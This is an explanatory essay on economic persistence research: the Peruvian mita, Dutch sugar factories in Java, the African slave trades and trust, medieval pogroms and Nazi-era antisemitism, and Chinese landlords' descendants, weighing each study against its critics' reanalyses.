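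Migration is another possible channel. Men could escape the draft by leaving their community, though they gave up their land and risked severe punishment. In the 1689 records, 52.5 percent of people in 14 exempt districts had ancestors assigned to live elsewhere, compared with 35 percent in 15 mita districts. Mita districts also have 47 percent fewer surnames today, according to *Migration as a channel of persistence* (Carpio and Guerrero, 2016), as one would expect if few newcomers had settled there. If the people who fled were unusually skilled or healthy, and passed on those advantages, their departure might explain some of the gap, rather than what happened to the land. The data needed to estimate how much are lacking.

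### A fragile estimate and a disputed border

Conley and Kelly retested the consumption result in the version that controls for distance to the border. Adding a simple trend in latitude and longitude raised its p-value from 0.001 to 0.32. With their preferred method it was 0.19.

Dell's article had already reported much the same weakness, since almost none of its consumption estimates that control for latitude and longitude are significant at the usual level. In the sample within 100 kilometres, controlling for distance to the border gives an estimate of −0.277 on the logarithmic scale (standard error 0.078), while the most comparable control for latitude and longitude gives −0.151 (standard error 0.189). The estimate roughly halves and its standard error more than doubles, so the data are consistent with both a loss of a third and no loss. The household survey covered only about a quarter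 of the districts, too few to distinguish a sudden change at the border from a gradual one across it.

Dell's stunting result holds up better, though Conley and Kelly did not retest it. With that same surface in latitude and longitude, her estimates run from 7 to 11 percentage points, and most are significant. However, the standard errors on these estimates treat each district as independent of its neighbours, which Conley and Kelly consider unreliable, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. A difference in child health across Dell's line still seems likely, but whether the mita caused it depends on whether the line is in the right place.

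Abad and Maurer (2025), in *The long shadow of history*, argue that no such line existed. The two economists, who also wrote the 2021 critique of the persistence literature, assembled records on 500 indigenous settlements across modern Peru to study both the mita and the encomienda, a grant that let individual Spaniards demand labour and tribute. Forced labour did serious harm at first, but its effects had nearly disappeared before colonial rule ended. They found no significant differences in literacy, access to land, road density or night-time light from the nineteenth century onwards.

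Their blog post *The arm of history is long, but not always strong* (2025) explains the disagreement about the border. Dell identified the colonial provinces that owed conscripts and classed every modern district within them as a mita district. But in practice a colonial province consisted of the places where members of its communities lived, so its territory changed when they moved. On Abad and Maurer's map, conscripted and exempt settlements are mixed on both sides of Dell's boundary. They also object that Dell's sources on banditry and unrest cover only places inside the boundary, and that the historians Dell cites never claimed that Spain discouraged haciendas to protect the mita.

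This explanation of why the mita's effects faded is well supported. Migrants to a new community were exempt from the labour draft, some villages bought their way out, and the people of Jauja refused to report. Far fewer men arrived at Potosí than the official quota required. By the time Spain abolished the mita, it was barely enforced.

Their null result is less conclusive as a refutation of Dell. It covers all of Peru and does not include consumption or stunting, the two outcomes on which Dell's claim rests. Also, if districts were misclassified at random, the errors would make a real effect look smaller rather than create a false one. Dell's claim would be damaged more if the districts on either side of the line differed for some other reason. Cusco's influence is an obvious candidate, since a city affects areas beyond its metropolitan boundary. Dell got similar results after excluding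 districts that had contained Inca royal estates, but that does not rule out Cusco's influence.

Dell restated the original findings in a 2021 overview. According to Abad and Maurer, Dell sent them useful comments on an early draft, criticised their historical data when a journal asked for Dell's opinion, and disagreed with their interpretation throughout.

Later work complicates both positions. Agüero and Campanario (2023), in *The Influence of Colonial Institutions during Economic Booms and Distributional Policies*, found that the penalty for living in the mita area had grown over the previous two decades, which does not look like a difference fading by a fixed fraction each generation. One plausible reason is that farmers who can reach a market gain more from an economic boom. They also found that cash transfers to poor households had eliminated the mita's effects among the youngest and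 poorest. If so, direct government payments closed a two-century-old gap quite easily for these groups.

### Sugar factories in Java

Dutch extraction in Java seems to have had the opposite legacy. Under the Cultivation System, introduced in 1830, the colonial government forced villagers to grow sugar cane for nearby factories and sold the sugar on the world market. Dell and Olken (2020) studied how those places later developed in *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy*.

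The Dutch chose the factory sites, so a simple comparison with the rest of Java would mostly reflect the advantages those sites already had. Dell and Olken instead identified nearby places that were similarly suitable for a factory but did not get one. Areas close to the old factories are more industrialised today than these alternative sites. They also have better infrastructure, and their residents are richer and have had more schooling.

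Dell and Olken used a boundary comparison like the one in Peru to study the forced cultivation separately from the factories. Each factory drew its cane from a surrounding catchment area, and villages just inside its edge had to grow sugar while those just outside did not. The villages inside have more village-owned land. They also have more schools and substantially higher levels of education, both in the past and today. Income from the village land could have paid for the schools.

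Cane loses sugar soon after cutting, so the Dutch had to process it close to the fields, and they needed transport to get the sugar out. The factories probably had lasting effects because a place with a factory, transport and experienced workers attracts other businesses. Each new business makes the place more attractive to the next, which can keep a district industrial long after the original factory has closed.

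The Javanese results contradict the simple claim that places subjected to extraction end up poorer than their neighbours. They do not show that Java gained from Dutch rule, because all the places compared were under the same colonial government, so any harm it did to the whole island would not appear in the estimates. The same limit applies in Peru, where Abad and Maurer point out that forced labour may have damaged the entire country without leaving a difference between districts. For the same reason, neither study directly tests the argument about settler mortality and institutions, which concerns whole countries.

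The two cases suggest that the lasting local effect of extraction depends on what the colonisers needed to build there. Spain forced men to leave their villages and work in distant mines, so it had little reason to invest in the villages. To make sugar, the Dutch had to invest in the areas where the cane grew.

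## Slave trades, trust and what families pass on

The mita and the sugar factories affected places through their land, roads and schools, so a family that moved away left most of those effects behind. The effects of the African slave trades may move with people, if those who lived through the trades taught their children to be wary of others. Researchers can test for this by studying people who no longer live where their ancestors did.

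Between 1400 and 1900, traders took about 12 million people from Africa across the Atlantic, and another 6 million across the Sahara, the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean. In *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades*, Nunn (2008) asked whether the countries that lost the most people are the poorest today.

### Slave exports and national income

Ship records show which coast captives left from, but not where raiders had seized them. Nunn therefore added records of the ethnic origins of 80,656 people taken across the Atlantic, from sources such as plantation inventories, baptism registers and notices about runaways. If 100,000 people left from a coastal country, and the records listed four people from that country for every one from the landlocked country behind it, Nunn would assign 80,000 to the coastal country and 20,000 to the landlocked one. In three samples that give both origin and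 port of departure, this method identified the right origin for 83 to 98 percent of people. The Red Sea figures are much less reliable, because the origins of about 1.3 million people are inferred from records of 67. Across all the slave trades he studied, Nunn estimates that Angola lost 3.6 million people, Nigeria 2.0 million and Ghana 1.6 million, while Botswana and Rwanda lost none.

Across 52 African countries, those with more slave exports per square kilometre had lower incomes in 2000. Where exports were one standard deviation higher, income was on average 0.36 to 0.62 standard deviations lower, depending on the controls. As an illustration, Nunn calculates that a country with the average income of $1,249 would have had $1,864 if its exports had been one standard deviation lower. But exports vary so widely that one standard deviation is roughly a fifty-fold difference.

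The historical evidence suggests that more prosperous, better-organized societies sold more captives, so this pattern probably didn't arise because poor, weak societies sold the most and then stayed poor. The Portuguese found no society on the coast north of the Zaire River that could support regular trade, so they chose to trade with the Kongo kingdom to the south, which had a central government and a currency. In Gabon, violent resistance kept the slave trade small. Countries that were more densely populated in 1400 also tended to export more people. Nunn infers that the ordinary estimates understate the damage, because the trade hit the more prosperous places hardest. His inference assumes that places ahead in 1400 would be ahead now if the slave trade hadn't happened. Sevilla argues in *Persistence* that the reversal of fortune among former colonies gives reason to doubt that assumption.

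Nunn also used each country's distances from the main slave markets as instruments for its slave exports. The estimated effects were larger than in the ordinary regressions, but the distances predict exports only weakly. With controls for geography and colonial power, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect had no finite limits. When Sevilla re-ran this analysis, the standardised effect was −0.52 (standard error 0.12) without controls, −0.53 (0.36) with controls for geography and colonial power, and −0.36 (0.34) after adding earlier prosperity. Sevilla emphasises the last step, but the estimate had already lost statistical significance when the geography and colonial power controls tripled the standard error. The measure of earlier prosperity is also questionable, because it combines early population with output of gold, oil and diamonds. The weak instruments therefore seem a bigger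 problem than the missing control.

The ordinary correlation holds up somewhat better. Conley and Kelly found that its p-value rose from 0.003 to 0.022 when they added simple controls for latitude and longitude, and to 0.09 when they described location more fully and controlled for malaria. With their more cautious standard errors, it was 0.24.

Nunn suggests that slave raiding broke up states and kept villages from merging into larger communities, which left governments weak at independence. The income gap between the 26 countries with the most slave exports and the 26 with the least widened after the late 1960s. This is consistent with his explanation, but also with almost any other cause that held back the high-export countries after colonial rule. Nunn regards the analysis of mechanisms as exploratory because it covers only 52 countries.

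### Mistrust among descendants

By the end of the slave trade, the danger often came from people close by. In the 1840s the missionary Sigismund Koelle recorded how 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone had been enslaved. Just over 40 percent had been kidnapped, just under 25 percent had been captured in war, and almost 20 percent had been sold by relatives or friends. Another 16 percent had been enslaved through the courts, where accusers could use charges such as witchcraft to obtain slaves.

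Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, argue that suspicion was a useful habit during the slave trades and that parents passed it on. They used a 2005 survey that asked roughly 20,000 people in 17 African countries how much they trusted their relatives, their neighbours, their local council, their own ethnic group and other groups. Answers ran from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"). Nunn and Wantchekon matched each respondent's ethnic group to an estimate of how many people the Atlantic and Indian Ocean trades had taken from it, relative to its land area, and compared people within the same country.

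People from heavily raided groups were less trusting on all five questions. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure is associated with trust about 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations lower. The slave trade accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in trust in neighbours, so it is a very poor predictor of any one person's trust, but it can still produce differences in average trust between groups.

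Nunn and Wantchekon also estimated how strong an overlooked cause would have to be to explain away the result. Suppose adding controls moves an estimate from −0.20 to −0.16. Overlooked factors would then have to remove another 0.16, which is four times the 0.04 that the known factors removed. In their data this ratio ranges from 2.6 to 11.5. A weak overlooked cause is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but as Sevilla points out, the calculation cannot rule out a strong one.

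Nunn and Wantchekon's instrument is the distance from an ethnic group's historical homeland to the coast, which predicts exposure to the slave trade much more reliably than the distances in the income study. With it, they estimate effects of −0.17 to −0.25 points on the trust scale, similar to the ordinary estimates with the same controls. The method is valid if distance from the coast affected trust only through the slave trade. They argue that most of the region had no earlier overseas trade that could have affected trust separately. They also found no link between trust and distance from the coast in ten Asian countries, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out a link as strong as Africa's.

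That comparison is good evidence that coastal people are not less trusting in general, but weaker evidence against another coastal influence specific to Africa, such as earlier and heavier colonial contact. Nunn and Wantchekon could control for such contact only through measures like railways, explorers' routes and the number of missions.

### Separating ancestry from surroundings

A person may be mistrustful because of what their parents taught them, or because the local courts are poor and the neighbours cheat. The slave trade could have caused either. Both explanations predict the same pattern among people who still live in their ancestral homeland, so evidence to distinguish them has to come from people who live elsewhere.

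Here are some invented averages on the 0 to 3 trust scale:

| | Lives where the trade took few people | Lives where the trade took many people |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral group lost few people | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Ancestral group lost many people | 1.8 | 1.7 |

People who stayed put appear only in the top left and bottom right cells. Trust differs by 0.3 between these two groups, but their answers alone don't show how much of the gap comes from ancestry and how much from place. The movers in the other two cells let us separate the two. Having heavily raided ancestors lowers trust by 0.2 in either column, and living in a heavily raided area lowers it by 0.1 in either row.

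Nunn and Wantchekon ran a regression that included both the exposure of each person's ethnic group to the slave trades and the exposure of the place where the person now lived. Both mattered, but the ethnic group's exposure had at least twice as large an effect. According to Sevilla, 43 percent of the sample lived outside their ancestral homeland, so the comparison does not depend on a few unusual people.

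Nunn and Wantchekon also examined trust in the local council. People from heavily raided groups were more likely to call their councillors corrupt and to say that councillors did not listen. When they controlled for these opinions, the effect on trust fell by about half, from −0.141 to −0.072. The drop may overstate the role of bad councils, since a mistrustful person is likely to think any council corrupt.

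Movers often still deal with relatives and live among people from their own group. If the slave trade made those people less trustworthy, movers' wariness towards them would be a response to present conditions. The method therefore works better for trust in neighbours from other groups than for trust in family. Movers may also differ from people who stayed in ways that affect trust.

### A result that depends on three countries

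In Sevilla's replication, the estimated standardised effect of ancestors' exposure to the slave trades on trust in neighbours was about −0.19. A stricter version, which used the instrument and controlled for the exposure of the place where people now live, gave −0.10, with a standard error of 0.03. But Morgan Kelly had pointed out in 2020 that the trust result depends on respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria, and Sevilla confirmed this. Without those respondents, the stricter estimate shrinks to −0.03, with a standard error of 0.04.

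Sevilla still accepts the result, with some hesitation, because these respondents make up a quarter of the sample. Their exclusion is also not decisive because it removes much of the exposure that the study is about. By Nunn's estimates, about 63 percent of the captives taken across the two oceans from the 17 surveyed countries came from these three countries. Without them, the estimate has a 95 percent range of about −0.11 to +0.05, which includes both zero and the full-sample estimate of −0.10.

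Conley and Kelly found weaker support for the trust result than for the income result. The p-value for trust was below 0.001 with simple controls for latitude and longitude, but rose to 0.58 when they used their fuller description of location and added indicators for the Fon, Yoruba and Ibo areas. These groups live mainly in Benin and Nigeria, so this test and Kelly's earlier one probably reflect the same weakness. Because Conley and Kelly made both changes together, their test does not separate the effect of clustering among nearby places from the effect of those three areas.

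Berggreen-Clausen and Gokmen, two economists at Lund University, also found that the effect comes mostly from areas that suit the tsetse fly, which spreads sleeping sickness.

Critics have shown that the evidence comes largely from one stretch of West Africa, where the slave trade was exceptionally intense, so something else peculiar to that region could have produced the pattern. This does not rule out an effect of the slave trade there. New surveys in Angola, which lost more people to the slave trade than any other country, and the Democratic Republic of Congo could help settle the question, because the 2005 survey included neither. If the slave trade reduced trust, heavily raided groups in those countries should also be less trusting than their neighbours.

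### Immigrants' children, the plough and the Church

The same reasoning applies to comparisons between countries. Immigrants' children who grow up in one country share the same laws and job market. If their behaviour still varies with the history of their parents' countries, their families must have passed something on to them.

The plough study by Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn largely fails this test. Sevilla's near-zero estimate comes from 79,697 women in the United States whose mothers came from 126 countries. The link between ancestral plough use and paid work reaches a p-value of 0.047 only with a control for average income in the mother's country, which the plough may itself have influenced. The p-value rises to 0.21 after an adjustment for the five outcomes in the study. Even with the income control, the standardised effect on women's work is only −0.03. For attitudes to gender among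 immigrants' children in Europe, adding the control reverses the sign of the effect, from +0.17 to −0.16. Neither figure is reliable unless there is a good reason to prefer one set of controls.

Jonathan Schulz and three co-authors (2019) argue that the medieval Western Church opposed practices such as cousin marriage and polygamy, and so weakened the extended families that had organised much of social life. In their account, people who depended less on their kin then became more individualistic, less conformist and more trusting of others. They compared how long each country had been under the Western Church between about 500 and 1500 with the results of modern psychological surveys.

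The table gives Sevilla's standardised effects, with standard errors in parentheses. A negative figure for the plough means less paid work among women, and a positive one for the Church means more individualism.

| Comparison | Ancestral plough use | Time under the Western Church |
|---|---|---|
| Between countries | −0.32 (0.15) | 0.49 (0.07) |
| Between countries, with an instrument | −0.78 (0.37) | Not attempted |
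| Between regions of Europe | Not attempted | 0.03 (0.01) |
| Among immigrants' children | −0.01 (0.01) | 0.12 (0.01) |

The Church result holds among 45,196 immigrants' children in Europe and remains significant after an adjustment for the number of outcomes tested. The standardised effect is 0.12, about a quarter of the 0.49 found between countries, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Each is measured against the spread of its own sample, and individuals differ from one another much more than national averages do. If the spread of national averages were a third of the spread of individuals, 0.49 between countries would correspond to about 0.16 between individuals, so 0.12 could represent most of the original effect. The same conversion would turn the plough's −0.32 into about −0.11, still far larger in size than the −0.01 found among immigrants' daughters.

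The plough study has slightly better evidence of causation. Its soil instrument gives a large effect on women's work, but the p-value is 0.16 after adjustment for five outcomes. Schulz and colleagues had no instrument and relied on historical and anthropological research to argue that the Church was responsible. So the plough may have had a lasting effect without parents passing it on. Parents do seem to pass on some difference that is associated with the Church's history, whether or not the Church caused it.

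Neither cross-country result holds up well when location is controlled for. Conley and Kelly found that the p-value for the plough rose from below 0.001 to 0.045 with controls for region and latitude, and to 0.28 with their fuller description of location. For the other study, they tested the link from close kinship to individualism, not the Church itself, and the corresponding p-values were 0.039 and 0.19. Sevilla replies that controlling for world region does not change the results for immigrants' children. The calculation does show this, but it does not fully answer the objection. Mothers from countries with a long history under the Western Church also tend to come from richer countries with more schooling, and they may pass on the benefits of both even after moving to a new country.

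The method cannot isolate culture, because parents pass on genes, money, education, a language and a circle of acquaintances as well as beliefs and habits. Employers and neighbours may also treat people differently because of where their parents came from. A result near zero does not prove that culture is unimportant either, because a belief can persist in one setting and fade in another. The belief that married women should stay at home, for example, may last for centuries in a village where everyone shares it, but disappear within a generation when a family moves to a city where few people do.

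Nunn and Wantchekon acknowledge that slave traders may have captured more of the people who were trusting by nature, because they were easier to trick. If trust is partly genetic, the descendants of those left behind would be less trusting even if no parent had taught a child to be suspicious. They would also remain less trusting after moving elsewhere, so comparing people who moved can't show whether distrust was taught or inherited genetically.

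## Black Death pogroms and antisemitism in interwar Germany

The mistrust that Nunn and Wantchekon found in West Africa may once have protected people from kidnappers, but hostility to Jews had no comparable use in a town without Jews. Jews largely disappeared from Germany after the Middle Ages and returned in large numbers only in the nineteenth century. Voigtländer and Voth therefore present their pogrom study as evidence that a cultural trait can last for centuries without any economic benefit.

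The rumour that Jews had poisoned the wells spread from town to town after torture produced the first confessions. The pope and the medical faculties of Paris and Montpellier rejected the charge, with little effect. In Basel about 600 Jews burned to death in a wooden house that their killers had built for the purpose on an island in the Rhine.

To find out which towns had pogroms, Voigtländer and Voth relied mainly on *Germania Judaica*, a survey of Jewish settlement that scholars began in 1903. It draws partly on the memorial books in which Jewish communities listed their dead. In a 2011 version of the study, Voigtländer and Voth counted pogroms in 218 of 299 towns. For the published article, they assembled a sample of almost 400 towns with a documented Jewish community in both the Middle Ages and the interwar period, and their main regressions use up to 325 of them.

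### Six measures of hostility

The study compares towns with and without a plague-era pogrom on six later outcomes, controlling for population and the shares of Jews and Protestants. Voigtländer and Voth's *Reply to Guinnane and Hoffman* gives the estimates with and without Bavaria, the state at the centre of the later dispute. The table converts these estimates into differences between the two groups of towns, with 95 percent ranges calculated from the standard errors. The DVFP was a far-right party that stood in for the banned Nazi Party in 1924, and *Der Stürmer* was a violently antisemitic Nazi newspaper.

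| Outcome | All towns | Without Bavaria |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack on Jews in the 1920s | +6.1 points (1.6 to 10.5) | +4.6 points (−1.1 to 10.3) |
| Nazi vote, 1928 | +1.4 points (0.3 to 2.5) | +0.7 points (−0.2 to 1.5) |
| DVFP vote, 1924 | +1.5 points (−0.7 to 3.6) | +1.3 points (−0.1 to 2.6) |
| Jews deported after 1933 | +15% (0 to 32) | +18% (1 to 37) |
| Letters to *Der Stürmer* | +45% (9 to 92) | +45% (11 to 90) |
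| Chance of damage to a synagogue, 1938 | +12.4 points (2.2 to 22.6) | +13.5 points (1.9 to 25.1) |

The Nazi Party won 2.6 percent of the national vote in 1928, so 1.4 points was a large difference. But the ranges are wide, and several nearly reach zero.

Towns in different regions also differ in religion, wealth and politics. Voigtländer and Voth therefore matched towns that had a pogrom with nearby towns that did not. In Göppingen, for example, Jews were attacked during the plague years, while in Kirchheim, no more than 25 kilometres away, they were not. The link between medieval pogroms and interwar antisemitism remained in this comparison.

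Voigtländer and Voth found no link between Black Death pogroms and interwar antisemitism among members of the Hanseatic League, which specialised in long-distance trade, or among towns that grew quickly between the Middle Ages and the early twentieth century. They argue that this is because hostility to outsiders was expensive for merchants and newcomers diluted local beliefs. In the abstract of the published article, they claim only that persistence was lower in cities with high levels of trade or immigration.

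### Why local differences are harder to preserve

Antisemitism could have survived across Germany without these local differences. Passion plays accused Jews of killing Christ, and printed pictures and Martin Luther's tracts spread hostility towards Jews across many regions at once. Each generation could have learned it from these even if parents and neighbours passed nothing on. But such widely shared influences also tend to make towns more alike.

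If the gap in antisemitism between two neighbouring towns shrank by a tenth each generation, only about 8 percent of it would remain after 24 generations, even if the national average never changed. For the local pattern to survive, neighbouring towns had to keep some of their original difference through nearly six centuries of trade, migration and war, and for much of that time no Jews lived there.

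Voigtländer and Voth argue that conditions in Germany helped local antisemitism persist. Most of the towns were small, with at most a few thousand inhabitants in the Middle Ages, and people rarely moved or married elsewhere. Some places also had lasting reminders of antisemitism, such as the carvings on churches from Cologne to Brandenburg that show Jews in intimate contact with a sow.

Even if the local differences are real, they do not explain Hitler's rise to power. According to a summary on medieval.eu, the link between medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote was weaker in 1930 than in 1928 and disappeared as the party's appeal widened. Medieval history may help show where the early Nazis found supporters, but millions of later voters came from towns both with and without medieval pogroms.

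### Twenty attacks, and the riots of 1819

The most striking result, the roughly sixfold difference in attacks during the 1920s, is based on very few events, since only 20 of 320 towns had an attack. About 72 percent of the towns (roughly 231) had a medieval pogrom, so a ratio that large implies that around 19 of the attacks happened in those towns and one in the other 89.

If the medieval pogroms were irrelevant, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. If just one of the 19 attacks had instead taken place in a town without a pogrom, the ratio would have halved, and a split at least as uneven as the new one would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Both calculations assume that towns are independent of their neighbours, which Conley and Kelly's work on spatial clustering gives reason to doubt. The attacks are therefore suggestive evidence of persistence,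 but the other outcomes are also needed to make the case.

In 1819 the anti-Jewish Hep-Hep riots spread through many German towns, but where they broke out is only weakly related to where the medieval pogroms took place. If towns passed on their hostility at a steady rate, the pogroms should be more strongly related to the 1819 riots than to antisemitism in the 1920s, because four or five fewer generations had passed. If each generation passed on nine tenths of its hostility, the relationship should be about 1.6 times as strong.

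The weak link therefore counts against steady transmission but does not rule it out, since riots are rare and depend on local accidents, and some attitudes may affect behaviour only under particular conditions. But that second explanation needs independent evidence of what those conditions were. Otherwise it could be used to explain away any period in which the expected pattern failed to appear.

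### Outliers and the Bavarian problem

Guinnane and Hoffman (2025), in *Persistence and Historical Evidence*, reanalyzed the original data and concluded that a few towns produce much of the result. They circulated a first version in 2022, and the two sides exchanged several rounds of criticism before publication. In the regression for the 1928 Nazi vote, 16 towns had a much higher vote than the other variables would predict. Fourteen of these were in Bavaria, including ten in Franconia, its northern part.

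An ordinary regression estimates a difference in averages, which a few extreme towns can change substantially. Guinnane and Hoffman therefore also estimated the difference at the median, which extreme values affect much less. The estimated effect on the 1928 vote fell from 1.4 percentage points to 0.3 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The estimated effect on a composite of all six outcomes also fell by about four fifths.

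Voigtländer and Voth replied that there is no special reason to prefer the median. They reported that the results are generally significant across the first 60 percent of the distribution and also hold under a method that gives outliers less weight. The median lies within that range, so the two sides evidently used different specifications. A weak effect at the median would still be compatible with real persistence if medieval hatred survived in only a few places, but the finding would then be more about a few unusually hostile towns, most of them in Bavaria, than about German towns in general.

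Bavaria was unusual for reasons that had little to do with the plague. Hitler began his political career there and could speak there in 1928, when Prussia still banned him from speaking. Julius Streicher, who published *Der Stürmer*, had built a strong party organisation in Franconia. In the study's data, the Nazi vote share averaged 8.8 percent in Bavaria and 2.3 percent elsewhere. It averaged 15.3 percent in the part of Franconia where the organisation was strongest.

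Guinnane and Hoffman argue that medieval pogroms and Nazi votes had separate causes that happened to overlap in Bavaria. Political authority there had splintered by the time of the plague, especially in Franconia, and divided rulers were worse at protecting Jews. Pogroms and Nazi votes would therefore appear together even if no one had passed on hatred of Jews.

A high Nazi vote across Bavaria could not create the link by itself, because pogroms were about as common in Bavaria as elsewhere. The explanation works only if pogroms and Nazi votes were concentrated in the same parts of the state. In an invented example, Region F has ten towns, eight of which had a medieval pogrom, and the Nazis win 15 percent of the vote in every town. Region S also has ten towns, five of which had a pogrom, and the Nazis win 5 percent in every town. Across both regions, the Nazi vote averages 11.2 percent in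 towns that had a pogrom and 7.9 percent in towns that did not, even though the vote within each region is the same in towns with and without a pogrom.

Franconia did have frequent pogroms, so this is a serious possibility. Matching nearby towns should reduce this kind of error, since neighbouring towns would usually be in the same region. Guinnane and Hoffman are uneasy about matching, but it seems to be the study's best defence against this objection.

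Voigtländer and Voth say that the coefficients barely change when Bavaria is removed, which is fair for most outcomes. But the estimate for the 1928 vote falls by half, and neither that result nor the one for attacks in the 1920s remains statistically significant. Voigtländer and Voth are right that dropping more than 70 towns makes the estimates less precise, and that losing significance does not prove an effect has gone. Guinnane and Hoffman overstate their case when they write that the medieval pogroms have no effect outside Bavaria, because the results for letters and synagogues are at least as large there.

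### Deportations and liberal voters

Guinnane and Hoffman's objection to the deportation result is less persuasive. The original regression controls for a town's population, its percentage of Jews and the logarithm of its number of Jews. They call the last control redundant, and the result is no longer significant without it. But removing it lowers the estimate only slightly, from 0.142 to 0.135, while doubling the standard error. Nor is the control redundant, because it equals the logarithm of the population plus the logarithm of the Jewish share, and the regression otherwise includes the share only in its plain form, not as a logarithm. Including it makes sense because the number of Jews in a town limited how many people the Nazis could deport from it. When Voigtländer and Voth dropped the percentage instead, the estimate rose to 0.164 and became slightly more precise.

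Guinnane and Hoffman raise a harder problem by running a placebo test, which looks for an effect where the theory predicts none. In 1924 the DDP, a liberal party with strong Jewish support, also did better in towns with a medieval pogrom, by 1.1 percentage points. A good measure of inherited antisemitism should not predict a higher vote for such a party. The DDP result is not significant at the median, so it fails the same test that they apply to the Nazi vote. But the combined vote of the two liberal parties was significantly higher in pogrom towns at the median, by 2.9 points. The pogroms may therefore partly indicate some other feature of a town's politics.

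### What a medieval pogrom measures

Voigtländer and Voth treat the absence of a pogrom in a town where Jews lived as a sign of weaker antisemitism. Regensburg fits this interpretation poorly. Residents gathered to attack the Jews there, but the mayor, council and leading citizens had promised to protect them in return for taxes and did so, even against the Duke of Bavaria. In Nuremberg, an indebted new council allowed the killing with the emperor's permission.

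Strasbourg's leaders tried to protect the city's Jews in 1349, but the butchers' guild, regional nobles and the bishop wanted the Jews gone. Opponents removed the leaders from power, and the Jews were burned. Eleven years earlier, the same bishop and the regional nobles had joined the city's leaders to stop a pogrom nearby. The alliances had changed by 1349, though hostility toward Jews in the region probably had not changed much.

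Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2019), in *Negative shocks and mass persecutions*, found that the plague made persecution more likely, but that a more severe outbreak could make it less likely where the majority depended on the Jews' economic role.

Guinnane and Hoffman set out the consequences algebraically. In a simplified version of their argument, two equations describe each town:

pogrom = medieval hostility + other medieval causes

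Nazi vote = α × medieval hostility + other modern causes

Here α is the true effect of inherited hostility. Let H be the variance of medieval hostility, M the variance of the other medieval causes, and C the covariance between the other medieval and the other modern causes. If hostility is unrelated to both sets of other causes, a regression of the Nazi vote on pogroms gives

slope = (α × H + C) / (H + M)

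If C is zero, the other medieval causes act as noise and make the slope smaller than α, so the study would understate persistence. But if H = 1 and M = 3, the slope is 0.1 whether α = 0.4 and C = 0 or α = 0 and C = 0.4. A regression of votes on pogroms cannot distinguish these two cases without more information about the other causes.

Records of who governed each town in 1349 could provide some evidence on divided authority, which the original study doesn't control for, although it does control for several other characteristics of medieval cities. Guinnane and Hoffman think such divisions also explain why neighbouring towns differed so sharply, since people in these towns traded and intermarried, which should have spread a shared culture. This is a reasonable account of the pogroms, but it doesn't explain why a medieval council's decision should predict the Nazi vote within a pair of neighbouring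 towns, unless the same local differences somehow affected politics in the 1920s.

Critics accept that the synagogue result is statistically robust, but object that the government and the Nazi Party organised the attacks of November 1938, so the damage does not measure local feeling. Central orders can explain why the attacks were so widespread, but not why 21 percent of synagogues in towns without a medieval pogrom escaped damage, compared with 6 percent in towns with one.

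### Recoding the sources

Joseph Francis challenged the data, using large language models to recode the historical sources. According to Voigtländer and Voth's *Persistence Perpetuated, Response to Joseph Francis* (2026), he argues that the original findings are fragile and depend on doubtful coding choices. If towns were misclassified, the results would be wrong even if the regression were correctly specified. Guinnane and Hoffman raised a different objection, and their re-analysis used the original dataset.

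Francis's recoding changed roughly 8 percent of the entries. Voigtländer and Voth re-ran their analysis with the recoded data and report similar effects. Most of the individual outcomes were still significant, as was the composite of all six, and comparisons of nearby towns gave nearly identical results. They add that Francis did not report the composite or the nearby-town comparisons, and that Francis's codings contain many linguistic and historical mistakes.

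Accepting a critic's data for the sake of argument is a strong reply because the result then does not depend on whose reading is better. It answers the charge that the disputed codings created the overall pattern. The results for individual outcomes are less secure, particularly for the 1920s attacks, where reclassifying one or two towns can matter a great deal. Divided authority remains a problem with either version of the data, since a correctly recorded pogrom may reflect a town's weak council more than hatred among its townspeople.

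Some of the remaining disagreements require historical judgement about particular places. It is fairly safe to conclude that Halberstadt's Jewish community escaped, because records of dealings with Jewish moneylenders before and during the plague mention no violence. Voigtländer and Voth acknowledge that some other towns without a recorded attack may have had no Jewish residents when the plague arrived. A missing entry could mean that the townspeople spared their Jewish neighbours, that they had none, or that no record of the killing survived.

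## Whether revolutions and lost wars erase old differences

Historians can say little about how hostility to Jews passed through the two dozen generations between the plague and the 1920s. Revolutions and lost wars are easier to study because they happen at a known date and often remove what put one group above another, and researchers can then follow the same families through censuses and surveys. If the old ranking returns after the winners have confiscated the property behind it, something other than property must have preserved it.

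### China's landlords and their grandchildren

Few governments have tried as hard as China's to destroy the advantages of an old elite. During the land reform of the late 1940s and early 1950s, Communist work teams gave rural households class labels such as landlord, rich peasant or poor peasant. They seized the landlords' land and goods for poorer villagers, and many landlords died in the violence. Children inherited the labels, and a bad one could keep them out of university and good jobs. During the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, the authorities also attacked education, the other main way for a family to stay ahead. They closed schools and replaced the university entrance examination with political recommendation.

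*Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) links Chinese archival records to modern surveys and the census, and counts families labelled landlord or rich peasant as the old elite. The revolutions largely erased the elite's lead in income and schooling among their children, who grew up under Mao. But the elite's grandchildren now earn 17 percent more than people from other families. A later version of the paper reports an income lead of 16 percent and about 11 percent more years of schooling.

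In China, the income gap disappeared in one generation and returned in the next, which steady fading cannot explain. The pattern makes more sense if families have advantages that do not always show up in their incomes. Suppose the grandparents' skills, ambitions and connections raised their income by 30 percent, and each generation passes on 80 percent of this advantage. Under the old economy, the advantage would then raise the parents' income by 24 percent and the grandchildren's by 19 percent. If these advantages added nothing to incomes under Mao, and today's economy rewards them 90 percent as well as the old one did, the actual income gaps for the three generations are 30, 0 and 17 percent. All these numbers except the 17 percent are invented, but they show how a revolution could suppress an advantage for a generation without destroying it.

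The nature of the advantage is less clear. The 2020 version emphasises values. The elite's grandchildren are more individualistic, more favourable to markets and more likely to believe that hard work brings success. But they may hold these views because they have done well. The later version gives more weight to skills and to kinship networks that survived the revolutions. The old elite's descendants are ahead again, but by much less than before. Landlords had typically owned several times as much land as their neighbours, whereas the descendants' 17 percent lead is roughly what a year or two of extra schooling might add to a person's income.

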